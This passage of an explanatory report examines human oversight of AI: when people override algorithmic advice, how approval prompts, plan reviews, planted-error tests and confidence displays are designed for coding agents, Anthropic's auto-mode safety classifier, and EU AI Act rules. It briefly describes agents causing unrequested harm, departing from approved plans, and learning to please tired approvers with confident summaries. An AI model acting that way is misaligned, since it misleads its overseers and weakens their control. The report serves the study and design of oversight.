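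Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the best judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. The poorer judges presumably also had reasons for their overrides, so neither having a reason nor having years on the bench is enough to make an override right.

The 90% is a share of judges, and a judge whose overrides are poor on average may still make some good ones. Judges can also have goals that the misconduct rate doesn't capture. For example, a judge may release a single parent despite a high risk score, accepting a greater chance of a missed hearing so that the children can stay at home. That override may be right by the judge's own standard, even though it makes the judge look less accurate.

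Public scrutiny changes how often judges override algorithmic advice, but it doesn't clearly improve the results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Judges may have worried more about being blamed for releasing someone the algorithm had rated high-risk than about whether the advice was right.

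### When people and AI do better together

The judges' results fit those of *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

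One likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to accept the AI's answer. Someone who is usually less accurate than the AI will often replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI tended to underperform on decisions, such as classifying an image, and did better when people were creating something, such as a piece of text. An approver who can only allow or refuse is making a decision, while one who edits a draft is also creating something.

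Despite the average, people who are less accurate than the AI can still make good overrides. For example, some used a photo to improve its house-price estimates.

All these results come from systems quite different from a coding agent. Allegheny's tool and the bail algorithm estimated risk from records, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed dated from 2020 to mid-2023. Newer systems are often more accurate, which makes indiscriminate overrides more harmful, but users still know better than an agent what they meant by a request.

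### Which triggers lead to good overrides?

The studies rarely record both why a person overrode the advice and what would have happened if they had followed it, so linking the reasons for overrides to their results requires combining evidence from different tasks.

| Trigger | Result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information the system lacked | Better house-price estimates, and probably better decisions by screeners and some judges | The screeners' wrong scores were not random |
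| A visible obstacle, such as a one-way sign | Almost certainly better | Drivers' own reports are the only evidence of how often it happens |
| A nearer or easier option | Longer predicted routes for couriers | Nobody knows what advice the couriers received |
| A striking event | Worse decisions by some judges | The evidence is only suggestive |
| Familiarity with the setting | Larger losses in the Seattle driving simulator | The simulator gave traffic reports, not recommended routes |

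Overrides based on private information have the best record, but such information can be hard to tell from bias. A judge could describe either as experience, so it helps to ask for a fact that someone else can check, such as a new job or a threat to a witness, and then test whether such facts predict what defendants do.

Saving effort can also be a good reason to override advice when the effort adds to the cost. The Alibaba packers who chose larger boxes wasted some space by the software's measure, but a smaller box that takes five minutes to pack may cost more in labour than it saves in cardboard. If the couriers wanted to finish early, though, going to the nearest stop could have made them finish later.

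The most important gap in the evidence on drivers concerns routes that seem impractical, a reason that applied to 94% of the recorded deviations. Samson and Sumi report the extra time by the number of deviations, so their figures don't show whether drivers who rejected an indirect route lost more time than those who avoided a jam. A navigation company could find out by matching drivers who reached the same junction within a few minutes of each other, where one took the recommended turn and the other didn't. Researchers matched Uber and taxi trips in New York in a similar way. If the company also asked the drivers who deviated why they did so, it could compare the time gained or lost for each reason.

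## Which approval designs help people reject the right recommendations?

Making people think before they see an AI's answer helps them reject more of its mistakes, but they may also reject more of its correct answers. Automated checks catch far more clearly dangerous commands than people do. This is a reason to ask people for approval less often, and mainly when an action is consequential and they have information the system lacks.

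Several designs give approvers something that drivers already have:

| What a driver has | Similar design for an approver | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A usual route to compare with the app's | Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | More effort, and perhaps more rejections of correct answers |
| A view of the road, which shows when the app is out of date | A display of how sure the system is | People may ignore or misread it |
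| A map of the whole trip | Reviewing a plan or a group of related actions | One harmful step is easier to overlook |
| An arrival time | Planted errors and reports on what happened | Extra work, and closer surveillance of staff |
| A passenger who suggests another way | Two suggestions with reasons | Distraction, and doubts about good suggestions |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Approvers who decide before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with, just as commuters usually have a route in mind before the app suggests one.

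In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately. Three others encouraged people to think first by having them make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

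When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, compared with 48% in the designs that made them think first. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% when made to think first. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so thinking first recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion. On the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 30% of the time when they saw them immediately and 26% when made to think first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

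Overall accuracy in picking the ingredient was almost the same, at 56% and 57%. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people must have picked the right ingredient less often when the AI was right:

(56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% with immediate suggestions;

(57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67% after thinking first.

These figures are approximate because the published averages adjust for differences between participants. Thinking first seems to have lowered the acceptance of correct suggestions by about five points and raised the rejection of wrong ones by 16. People therefore became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more cautious.

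The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. People also tended to handle wrong suggestions better with designs they liked and trusted less. If a company picks the design users rate highest, people could therefore catch fewer errors.

Experts may respond differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately. The other eight made a diagnosis before seeing them and could then change it.

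Those eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's. Deciding first seems to have reduced the AI's influence without making the radiologists reconsider their judgement. The table shows how they did on findings where experts usually agree, because the correct answer is most reliable for those.

| | Saw the AI's answer immediately | Decided first |
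|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers accepted | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong AI answers overridden | 62% | 66% |

The two shares add up to 158% and 160%, a difference that could easily be chance with so few radiologists. Across all findings, the AI was right 94% of the time. At that rate, for every 100 AI answers, radiologists who decided first would reject about 1.9 more correct answers but only 0.24 more wrong ones. Deciding first would be worthwhile only if missing an AI error did at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer.

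Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so deciding first did not take noticeably longer. But radiologists who decided first found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The second effect could be a serious disadvantage in a hospital, where a disagreement is a good reason to ask someone else.

Mitchell and colleagues propose having people write down their view before they see an agent's recommendation, which would also leave a record for later audits. A developer can't write every command first without defeating the purpose of using an agent, but could set limits in advance, such as "local branches only", and the approval prompt could show those limits beside the command. The limits would be quicker to write than a full answer, and would capture what the developer meant before the agent's interpretation could influence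 it.

### Showing how sure the system is

A driver can often see that a traffic report is out of date. A navigation app could make this easier by fading old reports on the map, so drivers know when to rely on what they can see. An AI system can display its confidence for the same reason.

In one design, Buçinca and colleagues added a line showing how confident the AI was, but only when it was unsure. People did not do significantly better with this line than with the AI's explanation alone.

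The X-ray experiment suggests that one reason is the use of warning symbols. The radiologists saw a percentage for every finding, and a red triangle beside those the AI rated at 60% or higher. Among radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately, 20% reported findings rated at 55% to 59%, while 48% reported findings rated at 60% to 65%, a larger jump than a few points of confidence can justify.

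Some of the 28-point jump may be due to the findings themselves, because the radiologists who decided first also reported more of those above the threshold than of those below it (40% compared with 25%). But their increase was only 15 points, so the triangle seems to have had an effect of its own, even though the percentage beside it gave more precise information. An approval screen that marks some commands "safe" and others "risky" could have the same problem.

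Fogliato and colleagues had also warned participants that the percentages might not be true probabilities. If a system is right in only 70% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, the figure will lead people to accept too many of its recommendations.

Even with an accurate probability, an approver needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose an agent is 95% likely to be right, and refusing a correct command wastes two minutes. If a wrong command would take ten minutes to repair, the expected time lost is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes by approving and 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 minutes by refusing, so the approver should say yes. If the repair would take three hours, the expected loss from approving rises to nine minutes, and the approver should refuse or investigate.

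A more useful display might explain which part of a recommendation is uncertain. A developer can confirm or correct "I assumed you meant the branches on the shared server", but not "87% confident". This would help only when the system detects that it has made an assumption. An app whose map is missing a locked gate may assign full confidence to a route that goes through it.

### Reviewing plans and consequential actions

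A driver can look at the whole route before leaving, but a permission prompt usually shows only one action. Some actions are hard to judge alone. Suppose an agent reorganising a customer database creates a new column, copies the phone numbers into it and deletes the old column. The deletion looks alarming by itself, but it is reasonable if the copy worked. Someone who sees all three steps knows to check the copy before approving the deletion.

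A plan lets the approver do this before anything happens. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single actions, which suggests that users engage with the plans, but not that they reject the bad ones. An agent may also depart from an approved plan, so it would make sense for it to ask again before doing something the plan didn't mention.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest another design, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the person all the changes at once for review. This suits code changes that the developer can undo, but not emails, which the agent will already have sent.

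As agents carry out longer chains of actions, people can no longer approve every one. Instead, designers can require approval only for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse, and relax this requirement for agents that have proved reliable. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It also requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

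Asking less often helps only if the system chooses the right moments. Write r for the share of dangerous actions that reach the approver and c for the share of those that the approver catches. The approver then catches

r × c

of all dangerous actions. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a new design sent people only 90% of dangerous actions, they would have to catch just over 15% of them to do equally well (0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135). If having fewer requests let them catch half, they would stop 45% of all dangerous actions. But if the design sent them only a quarter of the dangerous actions, even perfect attention could stop no more than 25%.

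Approvers could also have more choices than "allow" and "refuse". LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people edit a proposed action as well. For example, a developer could remove one file from a list of deletions and approve the rest. This makes it easier to refuse part of a request, much as a navigation app makes it easier to leave a suggested route by finding a new one.

### Learning what happened

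Drivers learn when they arrive, but approvers may never find out that something they allowed did harm, so misplaced trust can last.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in an agent's output to check whether the person reviewing it catches them. Someone who misses them might need a break, a different task or more training. Changing only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did with its testers, makes these checks safe.

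Planting only errors would reward people for refusing anything that looks odd. A fair test also needs unusual requests that are correct.

A test that uses planted errors also needs enough of them. Suppose an approver catches 60% of errors on average. Out of ten planted errors, this person will catch four or fewer about 17% of the time and look much worse than they are. If real errors occur once in 500 requests, planting ten at the same rate would take about 5,000 requests. A manager could plant them more often, but approvers might then expect errors and pay more attention than they would in ordinary work.

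This kind of monitoring has other drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff. Approvers working to improve their scores might also learn to recognise planted cases without getting better at finding real errors, which would make the scores less useful.

Approvers could also receive reports on real outcomes. For example, a developer who approved the deletion of 60 files last month might learn that colleagues had to restore two of them. These reports could come from the people who examine a system's results over weeks, whom Gaube and colleagues call systemic overseers. The reports would still leave out harm that nobody noticed.

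Feedback helped participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but the participants received it after every conversation. A monthly report might have less effect, because approvers may no longer remember why they approved a recommendation.

### Hearing two suggestions

A passenger can suggest another route and explain why. *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (Samson and Sumi, 2020) tried to recreate this with two recorded voices that discussed the route while the driver listened.

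After practising a regular route three times, thirty people each made nine trips in a driving simulator. Before each trip, the researchers asked them to imagine a regular day, being in a hurry or having plenty of time. The researchers expected drivers to prefer the regular route on a regular day, the fastest route when in a hurry and a new route when they had plenty of time. On three trips, a single voice recommended the expected route. On the other six, one voice recommended a different route, and a second voice recommended the expected one at one junction. Each voice gave a reason, such as "It will take us faster."

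Most drivers made the expected choice when they heard one voice, but fewer did after a conversation, and their confidence was also lower. On a regular day, average confidence was 5.9 out of 7 when drivers heard only the voice recommending the regular route. It fell to 5.6 when another voice had recommended the fastest route, and to 5.4 when another had recommended a new one. Drivers who took the new route on a regular day rated their confidence at 4.9 on average.

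Samson and Sumi see the lower confidence as a sign that the conversations helped drivers reflect on their choices and might lead to better ones later. But drivers may have felt unsure because two voices had disagreed. The pilot didn't track the drivers over time, so it can't show whether they learned anything.

The comparison also put the conversations at a disadvantage, because the single voice always recommended the expected route, and adding a voice that recommended something else could hardly make people choose that route more often. No choice was plainly wrong either, since a driver may want to try a new road on an ordinary day.

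A second AI could argue against a command in the same way. This would help if it raised a relevant fact, such as a colleague's recent work on a branch that the command would delete. But if it objected to everything, it would probably make approvers doubt good commands as well as bad ones. A better test than the driving pilot would have the second AI object to both good and bad commands, and measure how often people rejected each.

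### Replacing routine prompts with automated checks

These designs all have a person review the request. Anthropic argues that an automated check is better than a person at reviewing most of Claude Code's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a program called a classifier does this check and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to the classifier:

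| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, because they caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

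The test favoured the classifier because the testers had little private information. A developer who knows that a colleague still needs a file might catch a mistake that neither the classifier nor a stranger could recognise.

A good check must also allow safe commands, which the 89% figure doesn't measure. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic considers this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the 10% figure doesn't show how many blocks were necessary.

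An unnecessary block may do little harm, because the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This puts the user in a position more like a driver's, because going ahead takes more effort than refusing.

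Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence favours automated checks, but it doesn't come from a randomised comparison. Auto mode was optional at the time, so users or their employers had chosen it. Those users may have had different projects, more experience or better backups than those who stayed with manual approval. Random assignment would tend to balance out such differences.

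The percentages cover only flagged sessions, which could also distort the comparison. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 sessions per mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer even though the two modes were equally safe. There is no evidence that this happened, but it can't be ruled out from the published percentages.

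The true difference could also be larger than it looks. Auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption, so each session may contain more actions and more chances to do harm. A fair trial would randomly assign similar users to each mode, count harm across all their sessions and adjust for how much work the agents did.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In effect, it recommends automating routine checks and keeping human review for the actions that matter most.

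### Supporting the approver's attention and skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents gradually weaken the abilities that people need to oversee them. They draw on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. If automated checks handle every routine command, a developer may face only rare, difficult requests after weeks of hardly looking at the agent's work.

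They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train AI systems on people's approvals, treating each one as a sign of success. If tired approvers accept confidently worded summaries without checking them, the systems may learn to produce more such summaries and fewer useful warnings.

Their answer is to design both the software and the job around the approver's needs:

- Prompts at high-stakes moments could ask what assumption an approval depends on.
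- Employers could schedule breaks and move people between tasks.
- Approvers could regularly do the underlying work without AI, to keep the skills they need to judge it.
- Employers could reward careful review and drop targets that encourage people to approve as much as possible.

These are proposals drawn from earlier research, so their combined effect on approvers is uncertain. They also take time. A developer who codes without an agent one afternoon a week gives up about a tenth of the working week, and an employer will accept that only if the skill it maintains prevents serious mistakes.

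Some of the proposals could conflict. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an output should not benefit from its approval. That would remove the temptation to approve a command just to get a task finished. But the developer who wants the task finished is also the person who knows what the instructions meant. A company could ask the developer to confirm the intention and someone else to judge the danger, but this would require two people.

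A review method that keeps people interested may not help them find errors, either. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, experts disliked checking every grade. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses, focus on borderline cases or choose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two approaches direct attention to likely or important errors, but reviewers using the third could miss the worst ones.

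Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for matters that need no human judgement, and want people's attention saved for decisions that do. They differ from Anthropic over what else the human role requires. If the only aim is to reduce harm, as in the definition of effective oversight by Gaube and colleagues, a company should replace any prompt that an automated check handles better. Mitchell and colleagues reply that doing so may increase harm later, when a serious problem needs a skilled person and none is ready. Anthropic's figures cover only how well people and the classifier perform now, so they can't show whether this would happen.

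### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
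- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

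Article 14 requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't require a person to approve every output, so reviewing only consequential actions may be enough. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could train staff about automation bias and install a stop button without knowing whether staff ever reject the right outputs.

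For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article requires at least two qualified people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each reviewer would confirm 40% of false matches and 95% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 16% of false matches and about 90% of true ones. The benefit shrinks if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, or if the second sees the first one's answer and just agrees.
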